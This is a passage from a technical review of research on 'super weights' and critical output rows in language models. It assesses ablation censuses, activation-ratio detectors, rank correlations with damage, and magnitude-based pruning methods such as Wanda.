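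They also tested whether one prompt is enough to find the spikes by running OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages from WikiText-2 and recording which weight positions produced the largest spikes in the down-projections. Nine positions did so in all 1,000 passages, and the next most frequent did so in 63.3%. The spikes at those nine positions are therefore a stable property of the model. But the published list has only two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in layer 1, while the nine positions range from layer 1 to layer 12. At least seven of the nine are not on the list, and a reliable spike is not by itself evidence that the model needs the weight.

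Weights that a model needs may be poor ones to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top-ranked weights, from 100 to 8,192 of them, and froze the rest. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 60.7% in OLMo-1B and 73.3% in OLMo-7B to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random positions in the same layers of OLMo-1B raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once. They call all the top-ranked weights super weights, but the published list has only two for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B. Nearly all the weights they trained were therefore large weights that are not on that list.

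### Converting perplexity to loss

To compare these results with the relative changes in loss that Tzanakakis and colleagues report, one takes the natural logarithm of each perplexity. For OLMo-7B in the replication:

$$\ln 9.59 \approx 2.26, \qquad \ln 42{,}024 \approx 10.65, \qquad \frac{10.65 - 2.26}{2.26} \approx 3.71$$

For OLMo-7B, the 4,382-fold rise in perplexity is thus a 371% rise in loss. For Llama-7B, the 214-fold rise in perplexity that Yu and colleagues measured is a 309% rise in loss, from 1.74 to 7.10. The damage to OLMo-7B looks 20 times as bad as the damage to Llama-7B when measured by the growth in perplexity, but the relative rises in loss are similar.

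Converting perplexity to loss can also change how an experiment is interpreted. Restoring the massive activation in Llama-7B recovered 42% of the lost accuracy and lowered perplexity from 1,211 to 721, but loss fell only from 7.10 to 6.58, which is about 10% of the damage. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, so it can recover, or fall only a little, while the model's predictions remain very poor. In OLMo-7B, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5% when perplexity passed 42,000.

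Converted figures are still hard to compare between papers because their baselines can differ. Yu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.51 for the intact OLMo-7B on WikiText-2, and Subramanian and colleagues measured 9.59, presumably because they processed or scored the text differently. The same absolute rise in loss would be a 416% increase over the first baseline loss and a 371% increase over the second. The difference can be larger between model families. *Prox* (2026), which presents a method for skipping hidden channels, gives Gemma-3-12B's much larger vocabulary as a reason not to compare its perplexity with that of other families. A larger vocabulary can split text into fewer, longer tokens, which gives the model more to predict at each step.

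The logarithm of a perplexity also gives the average loss only if the losses were averaged before being exponentiated, as in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). If two runs have losses of 2 and 10, their average loss is 6, but the logarithm of their average perplexity is 9.3. Infinite perplexities can't be converted to usable losses. In exact arithmetic, a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite perplexities of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B probably mean that the numbers exceeded what the computer could represent. They are evidence of collapse but don't show which model suffered more.

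The damage figures are not directly comparable because they come from removing different numbers of weights. The figure for Llama-7B comes from removing one scalar, the figure for Phi-3-mini from six, and the figure for OLMo-7B from two. The published list for OLMo-7B has four, and the replication does not identify which two were removed. Dividing the damage by the number of weights would not make the figures comparable, because the effects of separate removals need not add up. Nor are they directly comparable to the effect of removing a row, which contains thousands of scalars besides the super weight.

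### What single cases can establish

Two groups have shown that zeroing a handful of weights can ruin a model with billions of them. One clear case would be enough to prove that these "super weights" exist, and there are now several. In Llama-7B, zeroing 7,000 other large weights did not ruin the model, so the effect is not common to all large weights.

A list of super weights can't show how common they are across models, because it includes only models in which the search succeeded. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post for the company Ceramic AI, also reports failures. He applied the search to four mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many small feed-forward networks and sends each token to only a few of them. He counted a weight as a candidate if the values entering and leaving the down-projection both exceeded 50. All four models had candidates,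 but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when he zeroed its candidates. Some spikes in these values appeared only with the prompt that Yu and colleagues had used for their demonstration, and vanished when he averaged over 100 varied prompts.

In Wesel's sample of four models, an activation spike led straight to a critical weight only in Qwen3-MoE. Four models are too few for a reliable rate, and his guess that the way these models spread work among their experts protects most of them is untested. But his results show how selective reporting can distort the evidence. If he had published only the Qwen3-MoE result, it would have added another example of this pattern and left out the three models that didn't fit it.

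Selection also hides the relation between size and damage, because a weight enters the list only if it produces an extreme activation and removing it is disastrous. Both quantities are therefore always high, and readers can't tell from the list whether a larger spike means more damage or how often a large spike means none. The average damage on the list also overstates the damage to expect from the next spike someone finds. The strongest spike isn't always the one that matters. In OLMo-7B, removing the row that Tzanakakis and colleagues' activation ratio selects does 47 times less damage than removing the published one. To estimate how well magnitude predicts damage, researchers need to choose the rows by a fixed rule before measuring any damage, and then report the harmless ones too.

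## Twenty-two models compared against control rows

Tzanakakis and colleagues committed to one row in each of 22 models before removing anything, so they couldn't try several rows and keep the most damaging one. They reported the result for every model, so their census includes the harmless rows that a list of super weights leaves out. They also compared each chosen row with ten others from the same layer, five picked at random and five picked for the size of their weights.

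### Choosing a row

The detector needs one run of the model on one short input. For text models, the input was the first 20 non-empty lines of the WikiText-2 test set, cut off at 512 tokens. For DNA models, it was a fixed stretch of 504 bases taken from the gene ACTB. The detector then computes the activation ratio of every output row k in every layer l:

$$a_{lk} = \frac{m_{lk}}{\text{median}_j\, m_{lj}}, \qquad m_{lk} = \max_t |y_{lk}(t)|$$

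Here t indexes the token positions and j indexes the rows of the layer. Only a row with a ratio of at least 5 could become the model's candidate.

Dividing a row's output by its layer's median changes which rows stand out. Suppose a row in an early layer reaches 600 where the median is 0.2, and a row in a late layer reaches 900 where the median is 3. The late row has the larger output, but its ratio is 300, compared with 3,000 for the early row. Similarly, in Llama-7B, row 3968 in layer 2 has the highest ratio, 3,959, but row 3968 in layer 30 has the largest absolute output.

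The threshold of 5 is low compared with the ratios in these models. The candidate in Mistral-7B has a ratio of 1,714, the highest of the 131,072 rows in the model's 32 layers. Evo2-7B was the only model tested in which no row passed. This is evidence that none of its rows has an outsized output on the one DNA sequence used. It is only weak evidence about whether the model has a critical row, because Tzanakakis and colleagues did not remove any rows from it, and a row can matter without having an outsized output.

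### Controls and the measure of damage

The five random controls were drawn from the candidate's own layer with a fixed random seed. The five top-norm controls were the rows with the highest operator norms in that layer, excluding the candidate. Using the same layer matters because the model depends on some layers more than others. A candidate in an important layer could easily seem more important than a row from an unimportant layer, even if it were typical of its own layer.

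Each candidate and each control was then suppressed on its own, first by 50% and then by 100%, and restored before the next test. The measure of damage was the relative change in native loss, which meant a different test for each kind of model:

| Group | Models | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Text decoders (10) | Llama-7B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B, Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B), SmolLM2 (135M, 360M, 1.7B) | 100 windows of 512 tokens from WikiText-2 |
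| Text encoders (6) | MosaicBERT, ModernBERT (base, large), EuroBERT (210M, 610M, 2.1B) | 256 windows of 512 tokens from WikiText-2, 15% of tokens hidden |
| DNA decoders (4) | GENERator-v2 (eukaryote 3B, prokaryote 1.2B and 3B), GenomeOcean-4B | 100 windows of 512 bases from the human genome |
| DNA encoders (2) | DNABERT-2, NTv3 | 256 windows of 600 bases from the human genome, 15% of tokens hidden |

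For the encoders, every condition masked the same tokens, so a change in loss could not come from masking tokens that were harder to predict.

The result for each model is the gap between the candidate's effect R and the median effect of its five controls:

$$G = R_{\text{candidate}} - \text{median}(R_1, \dots, R_5)$$

A model counts as a win for the detector when G is above zero.

### Against random rows

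At 50% suppression, the candidate did more damage than the median random control in 18 of the 22 models. At full ablation, it did more damage in 20. The median gap was 0.60 percentage points at 50% suppression and 0.88 at full ablation.

If candidates were no different from their neighbours, each would be equally likely to take any of the six places in a ranking with its five controls, so it would beat the median control half the time. The chance of 18 or more wins in 22 would then be about 0.2%, and of 20 or more about 0.006%. These figures assume that the models are independent, which they are not, and Tzanakakis and colleagues present no formal test of this kind. Their intervals on the median gaps, which they computed by resampling the 22 models with replacement 5,000 times, also assume independence. Still, the result would be hard to attribute to luck.

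The exceptions were MosaicBERT, NTv3 and two of the Qwen2.5 models. The replication by Subramanian and colleagues had searched the Qwen2.5 family only by weight size, whereas the census searched four of its models by activation. All four had a row with a ratio of at least 5, but in two of them the effect of suppressing that row did not stand out from the effect of suppressing its controls. This makes it more likely that some Qwen2.5 models have no single critical row, although the detector could have missed one.

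### Many wins, small effects

Removing the candidate usually doesn't do serious harm, despite its win rate of 20 in 22. Half of the models had a gap smaller than 0.88% or no gap. For a text model with a loss of 2.5, a rise of 0.88% is 0.022, which raises perplexity by about 2%.

The two results are consistent because the win rate depends only on whether a candidate row has a larger effect than the controls, not on how much larger. Ordinary rows have almost no effect on the loss. In layer 2 of OLMo-7B, the median effect of five random controls was less than one part in a million, so a candidate that raises the loss by 0.01% counts as a win, just like one that breaks the model.

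Ablating the candidate severely damages a few models. Tzanakakis and colleagues report that full ablation changed loss by −0.79% to +698.87%, with the largest increase in SmolLM2-1.7B. An increase that large would raise a loss of 2.5 to about 20, while guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8. SmolLM2-1.7B without its candidate is probably worse than even guessing because it makes confident predictions that are wrong. Cases like this would dominate an average over the 22 models, so the median is a better summary of what to expect from a new model, while the range shows how severe the damage can be.

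In a typical model, much of the damage from removing a row has already occurred when the row is halved. The median gap at 50% suppression is 0.60 points, whereas it would be 0.44 if the damage were proportional to the amount removed. If the loss rose with the square of that amount, as it should for small changes near a minimum of the training loss, halving a row would do a quarter of the damage of removing it, and the gap would be about 0.22.

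### Against other heavy rows

Comparing the candidate with random rows is a weak test of magnitude because the random rows had far smaller operator norms. Perhaps removing any row with large weights would have done more damage than removing a random one. The top-norm controls test this, since they are the next rows in the layer when ranked by weight. If large weights were enough to make a row important, removing these rows should also damage the model.

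Fully ablating the top-norm rows raised the loss by a median of 0.110%. Ablating the candidate did more damage in 19 of the 22 models, and in 20 of 22 at 50% suppression. A large norm is therefore not enough to make a row important, even in the candidate's own layer.

In the two layers that Tzanakakis and colleagues examined most closely, one in SmolLM2-1.7B and one in a GENERator model, a typical row below the detector's threshold changed the loss by about 0.001%. If other layers are similar, the 0.110% change for heavy rows is roughly a hundred times the effect of an ordinary row, though still very small in absolute terms. Norm also gives some enrichment.

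A more serious gap in the test is that the candidate itself has the highest norm in its layer in all but one model, so the controls are the rows ranked second to sixth. Picking the heaviest row of the right layer would have given almost exactly the same win rate as the detector. The comparison rules out the claim that heavy rows in general are important, but damage could still rise so steeply with norm that it is large only for the heaviest row. Tzanakakis and colleagues conclude that ranking by weight does not recover the same order of damage as selection by activation. That is fair for the lower-ranked rows, but the two methods almost always pick the same top row.

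In this census, activation mostly adds the choice of layer. The detector compares rows across the whole model, while the top-norm controls all come from the layer it has already chosen. A fairer test would also let a weight-based method choose its own layer, then remove the rows it picked. Subramanian and colleagues came closest to this by ranking single weights by size across all layers. Eight of the ten largest, and 52 of the 100 largest, were in down-projections, one of the seven kinds of matrix they scanned. Size pointed to the right kind of matrix, but it didn't identify critical weights in the five models where they relied on it alone. The size of a single weight is a cruder measure than an operator norm, so this doesn't settle how well norms would do.

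### When detectors disagree

The activation ratio is one of several reasonable ways to define an extreme row. Another is to take the largest absolute output. For 16 of the 22 models, Tzanakakis and colleagues used the ratio. The other six rows date from an earlier protocol based on the size of activations, and they kept those rows rather than choosing again. In two of the six models they also removed the row with the highest ratio, which allows a direct comparison:

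| Model | Row removed | Why it was chosen | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Layer 1, row 269 | Published super weight | +111.8% |
| OLMo-7B | Layer 2, row 269 | Highest activation ratio | +2.4% |
| DNABERT-2 | Layer 5, row 603 | Largest absolute output | −13.2% |
| DNABERT-2 | Layer 8, row 603 | Highest activation ratio | +10.7% |

The ratio selects the far less important row in OLMo-7B but the more important one in DNABERT-2, so neither rule is reliably better at identifying the more important row.

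Within each model, both rules choose the same coordinate of the residual stream and disagree only about the layer. In NTv3, one rule selects row 1472 in layer 6 and the other selects row 1472 in layer 11. In Llama-7B, both select row 3968, but in different layers. Magnitude seems to be good at finding a coordinate that carries extreme values, but several layers may write to that coordinate, and the size of what they write is a poor guide to which of them the model needs. In Llama-7B, the late row may remove the large value that the early row created, since Sun and colleagues found unusually large norms in its successor, Llama 2 7B, both in layers that create such values and in layers that remove them.

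OLMo-7B also shows that a row can contain a published super weight without being critical by itself. The row that the ratio selects, in layer 2, contains one of the super weights listed in Apple's *The Super Weight*, yet removing it worsens performance by only 2.4%. This is probably because Yu and colleagues found the later super weights after zeroing the earlier ones, and the later ones may matter mainly when the earlier ones are gone. The detector narrowly missed the layer 1 row, which it ranked second among all 131,072. On 24 other passages of text, the highest ratio fell on the same row in 83% of cases, compared with 100% for Llama-7B and Mistral-7B.

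The choice of input can matter even more than the choice of rule. Tokenizers usually add special tokens to mark the beginning and end of a sequence. With those tokens, row 603 in layer 5 of DNABERT-2 has an activation ratio of 152.7. Without them, the same weights give a ratio of about 1.0, and the detector would have missed the row. This sensitivity to input is another reason for caution about the Evo2-7B result, where the search found no candidate but used only one sequence.

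### A figure that does not fit

The DNABERT-2 row that supposedly lowers the loss by 13.2% is the model's frozen candidate, one of the 22 rows in the census. But the lowest effect Tzanakakis and colleagues give for any candidate at full ablation is −0.79%, and they describe the DNABERT-2 candidate as doing great damage. These statements can't all describe the same measurement.

The negative figure is the more surprising one. Training reduces a model's loss, so removing a row afterward should seldom lower it by another 13.2% on the same task. The sign may be wrong, since +13.2% would fit both the range and the description. Or the two experiments may have prepared their inputs differently. A row whose output collapses when the special tokens are missing could well have different effects under the two settings, but the preprint doesn't include this explanation or any other. The preprint's public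 repository has the result files for each experiment, including the summed losses needed to recompute every effect, so the question should be easy to settle.

The enrichment holds whichever sign is correct for DNABERT-2. The model is not among the exceptions, so the census evidently counts it as a win. If −13.2% is correct, it should almost certainly count as a loss, which would lower the tally at full ablation from 20 to 19 of 22 and shift the median gap by one place in the ranking of models. The comparison of detectors would change more, because the two DNABERT-2 rows would then do nearly equal damage when ablated, removing the only clear evidence that the ratio can beat the older rule.

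### How far the result reaches

The 22 models amount to fewer than 22 independent cases, because models in the same family share most of their design and often much of their training data. They may therefore share a critical row, or lack one, for the same reason. The 22 models come from 12 families, including four models from Qwen2.5, three each from SmolLM2, EuroBERT and GENERator, and two from ModernBERT. The four exceptions fall in three families. If we count all of Qwen2.5 as a failure, which is harsh, the detector succeeds in nine of the 12 families. Coin flips would do at least that well about 7% of the time. The largest effects are too big for chance to be a good explanation in those models, but the evidence that enrichment is general is weaker than 20 out of 22 suggests.

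Three of the wins were also known in advance, because Yu and colleagues had already found super weights in those rows of Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B. Tzanakakis and colleagues included them as a calibration, so they test only whether the method reproduces known results. Without these three models, the count of wins against random rows is 15 of 19 at half suppression and 17 of 19 at full ablation, which is still strong.

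Five controls are enough to show what a typical row does, but not how rare critical rows are. If 1% of the rows in a layer were critical, a random draw of five would miss all of them 95% of the time. A layer with 4,096 rows could hold 40 more rows as important as the candidate, and the random controls would probably still look harmless. The census also tests only one candidate per model, so it can't count the critical rows in a model or detect damage that appears only when several rows are removed together. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two scalars in OLMo-7B, the loss rose by 371%, more than three times the rise from removing all of row 269 in layer 1, though the two tests used different baselines. If the two scalars came from the published list, they were in different layers, and no single-row test could have captured their combined effect.

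All of the damage measurements come from shrinking rows towards zero. Zeroing a high-gain row changes the residual stream much more than zeroing an ordinary one, and Sun, Chen and colleagues showed in their work on massive activations that a model may depend on a large constant value but not on its variation. Replacing each row's output with its average would have shown how many candidates do more than supply such a constant.

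The models are all open, with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and none is a mixture-of-experts model, the type in which Wesel found that most activation spikes led to no critical weight. One group carried out the whole census and reported it in a single preprint. The group did not record the exact version of the weights for NTv3, one of the exceptions, so nobody can be certain of repeating that measurement on the same weights. The census's code and results are public, which makes it easier to check than most such work, but no other group has published a repeat of the comparison with control rows.

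## Does a more extreme row do more damage?

The census found enrichment, but calibration is a stricter standard. It requires a rule that predicts damage from a row's score, for instance that a ratio of 300 means a rise in loss of about 20%. The rule would have to hold for rows not used to derive it, and rows with similar scores would have to do similar damage.

Most of the available tests measure only whether a score puts the rows in the right order. They use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For n rows without ties,

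$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where r_i is the difference between row i's rank by score and its rank by damage. A score that predicted amounts accurately would also get the order right, so a low ρ is evidence against calibration. A high ρ is not evidence for it, because ranks contain no information about amounts.

### Twenty-two rows from 22 models

Tzanakakis and colleagues first tested whether the damage from removing a row correlated with its spectral concentration q1 or its relative norm across the candidate rows in their census. A row's relative norm is its operator norm divided by the median norm in its layer. In the table, p is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed, in either direction, if the two quantities were unrelated.

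| Measure | Models | Suppression | ρ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | All 22 | Full | 0.074 | 0.744 |
| q1 | 10 text decoders | Full | −0.333 | 0.347 |
| Relative norm | All 22 | Full | 0.441 | 0.040 |
| Relative norm | All 22 | Half | 0.348 | 0.112 |
| Relative norm | 10 text decoders | Full | −0.042 | 0.907 |

Concentration does not appear to predict damage, and results from individual layers are consistent with this. In GENERator-EUK-3B, for example, at least one of the five heaviest neighbours was more concentrated than the candidate, yet removing the candidate did at least ten times more damage.

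The relative norm looks more promising, with a correlation of 0.441 across all 22 models. But the set includes both text and DNA models, and both encoders and decoders. A difference between groups can produce a correlation even when there is none within them, as with the ten invented rows at the start.

The type of model may well affect damage, because it limits how far the loss can rise before the model is no better than guessing. GENERator reads DNA in blocks of six bases. Guessing evenly among the 4,096 possible blocks gives a loss of about 8.3, only 30% above the intact model's 6.385. For a text model with a loss of 2.5 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss must rise by more than 300% to reach the same point. If the candidates in text models also tend to have higher relative norms, norm and damage will correlate across the panel even if they are unrelated within each type of model.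 The correlation disappears among the ten text decoders, which all share one kind of loss.

The p-value of 0.040 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Tzanakakis and colleagues report seven p-values for relations between structure and damage across models: the five above and two for the difference in q1 between a candidate and its heavy neighbours. If the seven tests were independent and there were no real relations, at least one p-value would be 0.040 or lower about 25% of the time. The tests overlap, so this figure is only a guide. The usual Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.007, but they state that they applied no correction. Correcting would matter little for the results that were far from significant, but the 0.040 result is the only one across models that favours magnitude, and it would no longer be significant.

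However, these samples are too small to show that norm and damage are unrelated. With ten models, ρ has to exceed about 0.63 to reach p < 0.05. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.65 to 0.60 around the text decoders' correlation of −0.042, which includes the 0.441 from the full panel. If the true correlation among text decoders were 0.44, a sample of ten would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Even with all 22 models, the interval for q1 runs from −0.391 to 0.513. The data are therefore evidence against the very strong relation that a calibrated score would need, but not against a moderate one.

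The candidates also differ too little in norm to provide a good test. Random rows had 3–8% of the candidate's norm, so if those rows are typical, most candidates have about 12 to 33 times the norm of an ordinary row in their layer. That range is less than threefold, while the effect on loss ranges from a slight improvement to a 699% rise. Each model contributes only one row, so any effect of the row's size can't be separated from the other differences between the models.

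### Thirty-six rows from one layer

Comparing many rows from the same layer removes the differences between models. Tzanakakis and colleagues did this for layer 4 of GENERator-EUK-3B and layer 7 of SmolLM2-1.7B, the layers that contain those models' candidates. They ranked all the rows in each layer by activation ratio and chose 36, evenly spaced by the logarithm of rank. They zeroed each chosen row separately and measured the loss on the same test data. The table gives ρ between activation ratio and damage.

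| Rows | GENERator-EUK-3B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 0.454 | 0.625 |
| All except the candidate | 0.406 | 0.592 |
| 21 rows with a ratio below 5 | 0.040 | −0.584 |
| 15 rows with a ratio of 5 or more | 0.639 | 0.975 |
| The same 15 except the candidate | 0.556 | 0.969 |

Across all 36 rows, a higher ratio goes with more damage in both models, and leaving out the candidate changes little. But these pooled correlations depend on the logarithmic sampling, which takes many rows from the top of the ranking and few from the rest. In SmolLM2-1.7B, which has 2,048 rows per layer, the 15 rows above the threshold probably come from about the top 1%. A random sample of 36 rows would probably have included none of them, and its correlation would have been closer to the correlation among rows below the threshold.

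Below the threshold, the ratio gives no usable information. In GENERator the correlation is close to zero. In SmolLM2 it is negative (p = 0.005), but the effects are only about 0.001% of the loss, and Tzanakakis and colleagues consider the sign of such tiny effects meaningless. Cherilyn and Safaai had a similar problem with hidden channels, where most single-channel effects were small and noisy. They therefore preferred to check whether the highest-scoring channels did more damage, rather than correlate scores with damage across all channels.

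Above the threshold, rows with higher ratios tend to do more damage, and in SmolLM2 this holds almost without exception. The result for GENERator is less certain because it is based on 15 rows, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9 around 0.639.

Some rows above the threshold did less damage than some rows below it. If every row above it had done more damage than every row below it, the correlations within the two groups would imply a pooled ρ of 0.78 for GENERator and 0.68 for SmolLM2. The measured values are lower, at 0.454 and 0.625, so the damage in the two groups must overlap, and the overlap is larger in GENERator.

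Tzanakakis and colleagues call the split exploratory. They fixed the threshold of 5 before the sweep, so they didn't choose it to produce these numbers, but they decided to analyse the two groups separately only after seeing the data. Their p-values for each group are therefore weaker evidence than the same values from a planned test. Repeating the analysis in new layers, with the split decided in advance, would test whether the pattern is real.

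They also chose two layers that were likely to show a relation. Each contains a candidate that does severe damage when zeroed, and the one in SmolLM2-1.7B does the most damage of any in the census. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the candidate did no more damage than zeroing a typical heavy neighbour. A sweep of that layer might show no useful ordering, even among rows with high ratios.

### A high correlation with a 130-fold reversal

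Three rows in the SmolLM2 layer show how little a high rank correlation can reveal about amounts:

| Row | Activation ratio | Rank by ratio | Rise in loss when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | 3,181.7 | 1 | 698.9% |
| 749 | 358.6 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 161 | 63.5 | 4 | 287.2% |

Row 749 has more than five times the ratio of row 161, but removing row 749 does about 130 times less damage. The model works almost normally without row 749, even though its ratio is the second highest in the layer.

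The correlation among the 15 high-ratio rows is nevertheless 0.975, because ρ depends only on how many places each row is out of order. With n = 15, the denominator in the formula is 15 × 224 = 3,360, so a ρ of 0.975 means that the squared rank differences add up to 14. If rows 749 and 161 trade second and fourth place, each is two places out, which contributes 4 + 4 = 8. That alone lowers ρ from 1 to 0.986, and the reduction would be the same if the two rows differed in damage by only 1%.

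Row 749 also can't rank lower than fifth by damage, because a drop from second to sixth would by itself add 16 to a sum that is only 14. At least ten of the 15 rows therefore raised the loss by less than 2.2%. The 0.975 mostly reflects the correct ordering of these fairly harmless rows, and the two rows that ruin the model have little influence on it.

Fitting a rule to some rows and using it to predict another tests calibration more directly. A power curve through rows 227 and 161 predicts that removing row 749 would raise the loss by about 425%, but the measured increase was 2.2%. No other rising curve through row 161 would do much better, since it would have to predict an increase of at least 287.2% for row 749.

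Tzanakakis and colleagues conclude that, above the threshold, the ratio strongly predicts how rows rank by damage but not how much damage each one does. The SmolLM2 rows support the second claim, at least for that layer. The first claim holds for the 15 rows as a whole but overstates how well the ratio orders the top of the ranking, which matters most to anyone looking for critical rows. It also goes beyond the evidence for GENERator, where the ordering may be strong or quite weak.

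A different statistic would have shown the problem more clearly. Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves instead of their ranks, but one extreme point can dominate it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, gives an example with 64 components in which Pearson's correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.42 (p = 0.0005), while Spearman's was 0.125. The error in the predicted amounts measures calibration more directly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) averages this error over the five components with the largest measured effects, then divides it by the range of the measured effects. A score that ranked components perfectly but misjudged the sizes of the largest effects would do badly on this measure.

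### When ordering is enough

A good ranking of the rows within a layer is useful for many purposes. In the SmolLM2 layer, testing the four rows with the highest ratios would find both rows known to be catastrophic, while testing the 2,048 rows in random order would take about 1,366 removals on average. The ratio doesn't need to predict how severe the damage will be, because removing each row measures the damage directly.

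This search could still miss critical rows, because the sweep tested only 21 rows below the threshold. If one in 20 low-ratio rows were critical, a random sample of 21 would contain no critical rows about a third of the time.

The evidence that scores can rank damage within a layer is stronger for other components. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) scored whole attention heads and feed-forward layers in five Pythia models, which are open text models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each score measured how strongly a component's output drives the layers that read it. The study then removed that output from the input of later attention or feed-forward layers and recorded the rise in perplexity. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and the rise in perplexity averaged 0.72–0.86 for removal from attention inputs and 0.86–0.96 for removal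 from feed-forward inputs.

Unlike the activation ratio or the operator norm, this score includes the weights that read a component's output. A large output that later layers barely use gets a low score, which may be why the ranking works so well. The test was also fairly easy, because Chen and colleagues picked only five components per layer and spread them out so that most pairs had very different scores. With five components, swapping two neighbours in the ranking still gives a correlation of 0.9. They caution that a component can contribute a lot without being necessary, and that their score complements removal experiments but doesn't replace them.

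A few exact measurements can sometimes improve a poorly calibrated score. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much a prediction would change if a component's activation were replaced with its value on another input. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, note that these estimates can be far off, but that measuring the components with the largest estimates is a strong way to use a limited number of measurements. Their method instead uses some of those measurements on a representative sample, then adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component. For feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with measuring only the components with the largest estimates, at the same running time.

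The correction works because many of the errors on a given input have the same sign. A shared correction like this would not help with rows 749 and 161, because their predicted damage would have to move in opposite directions and we can't tell from the ratio which row needs which correction. A practical alternative is to use the ratio to decide which rows to remove first and rely on the measured loss for everything else.

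Even this use is safer within a layer than between layers, where selecting by the ratio gave the far less damaging of two rows in OLMo-7B. The *reward-lens* experiments found a similar failure with a different score. Late feed-forward layers had the largest estimated contributions to the model's output, but intervening on them had almost no effect. Intervening on early layers, whose scores were unremarkable, had the largest effects. *reward-lens* attributes this to other paths compensating for a late layer, while nothing downstream can recover what an early layer supplies.

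The ordering may also be weaker for other parts of the feed-forward layer. Cherilyn and Safaai compared several measures of a hidden channel's size with their estimate of how much the loss depends on that channel in Llama-3.1-8B. The median rank correlation within a layer was 0.321 for the channel's average squared activation, 0.154 for the length of its gate row, and practically zero for the lengths of its up row and down column. These figures are not directly comparable with the sweep because they rely on estimated damage rather than the result of removing each channel. But they cover every channel in a layer, including the thousands of ordinary ones, for which a row's activation ratio was also uninformative.

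## Evidence from pruning whole channels

Pruning methods score every part of a model and delete the lowest-scoring parts at once, often half of the total. If a score misjudges which parts are important, the pruned model will perform much worse. Because so many parts are deleted together, pruning comparisons test scores on far more components than researchers can ablate one at a time.

Most of this evidence comes from removing hidden channels rather than output rows. Removing a channel deletes one weight from every output row but leaves the rows in place. Channel pruning therefore can't show whether a particular high-gain row matters, but it tests whether magnitude is a good guide to importance in the same layers.

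### From weight size to weight times input

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) traces the method's use as a simple, robust baseline to 2015 and cites a 2019 comparison in which it was still competitive. In those years engineers usually retrained a network after pruning it, which let the remaining weights adapt.

Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, and without retraining, magnitude pruning fails even when it removes relatively few weights. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) links this failure to large differences in input size. In large language models, a few features are about 100 times larger than the rest. As with super weights, a small weight on a large input can contribute more than a large weight on a small one, yet magnitude pruning removes the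 small weight first.

Their method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j \rVert$$

Here X_j lists the values of input j at every token of some sample text. The square of this score is the total squared change in output i from deleting the weight, so Wanda measures how much a deletion changes the matrix's own output. It does not measure how that change affects the loss.

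Wanda compares each weight only with others in the same output row, then deletes the same fraction of weights from every row. This worked better than comparing weights across a whole layer, but it means Wanda never compares one output row with another.

When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in LLaMA-7B, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. In LLaMA-65B, it fell from 67.0% to 62.7% with magnitude pruning and to 66.7% with Wanda. The gap can be much wider in small models. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that pruning half the weights in Llama 3.2 1B raised perplexity from 17.7 to 2,583 with magnitude pruning and to 53.1 with Wanda. These increases are equivalent to the loss rising by about 173% and 38%, respectively.

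### Small weights and large weights

Magnitude pruning relies on the claim that small weights can usually be removed. Its success does not imply that the largest weights matter most, though people often take it as support for that claim. Suppose a layer has 100 weights and the model needs only the 40th largest. Deleting the smallest 50 does no harm, even though the 39 largest are useless. Pruning the smaller half of the weights tests whether the ones the model needs are in the larger half, but not where in that half they rank.

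Some of the experiments already described removed top-ranked components, and their results count against the stronger claim. Removing the largest down-projection weights in five models did no harm, and removing the heaviest rows after the candidate in the 22-model census did almost none.

Even the weaker claim, that low-magnitude channels matter little, fails under some measures of magnitude. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) compared four scores for the channels of Llama-3.2, all computed from weights alone. Three used sums of norms, products of norms or the variance of the weights. Deleting the lowest-scoring 10% of channels by any of these three raised perplexity on LAMBADA by thousands of percent. The fourth score, peak-to-peak magnitude, depends on a channel's most extreme weights. Deleting the lowest-scoring 10% by this measure did much less damage, but perplexity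 still more than tripled, rising by 230%.

### A score built from activation and gradient

Cherilyn and Safaai score each channel by an estimate of how much the loss would rise without it. Let h_i be the value of channel i at a token (u_i in their notation), and let s_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to that value. A channel affects the loss through every coordinate it writes to, so

$$s_i = \sum_k W_{\text{down}}[k,i]\,\gamma_k$$

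where γ_k is the derivative of the loss with respect to coordinate k of the layer's output. Zeroing the channel changes coordinate k by −W_down[k,i] h_i. Putting all these changes into the second-order approximation used earlier for output rows, and again replacing the curvature with the squared gradient, gives the loss proxy:

$$\text{LP}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h_i s_i)^2\big]$$

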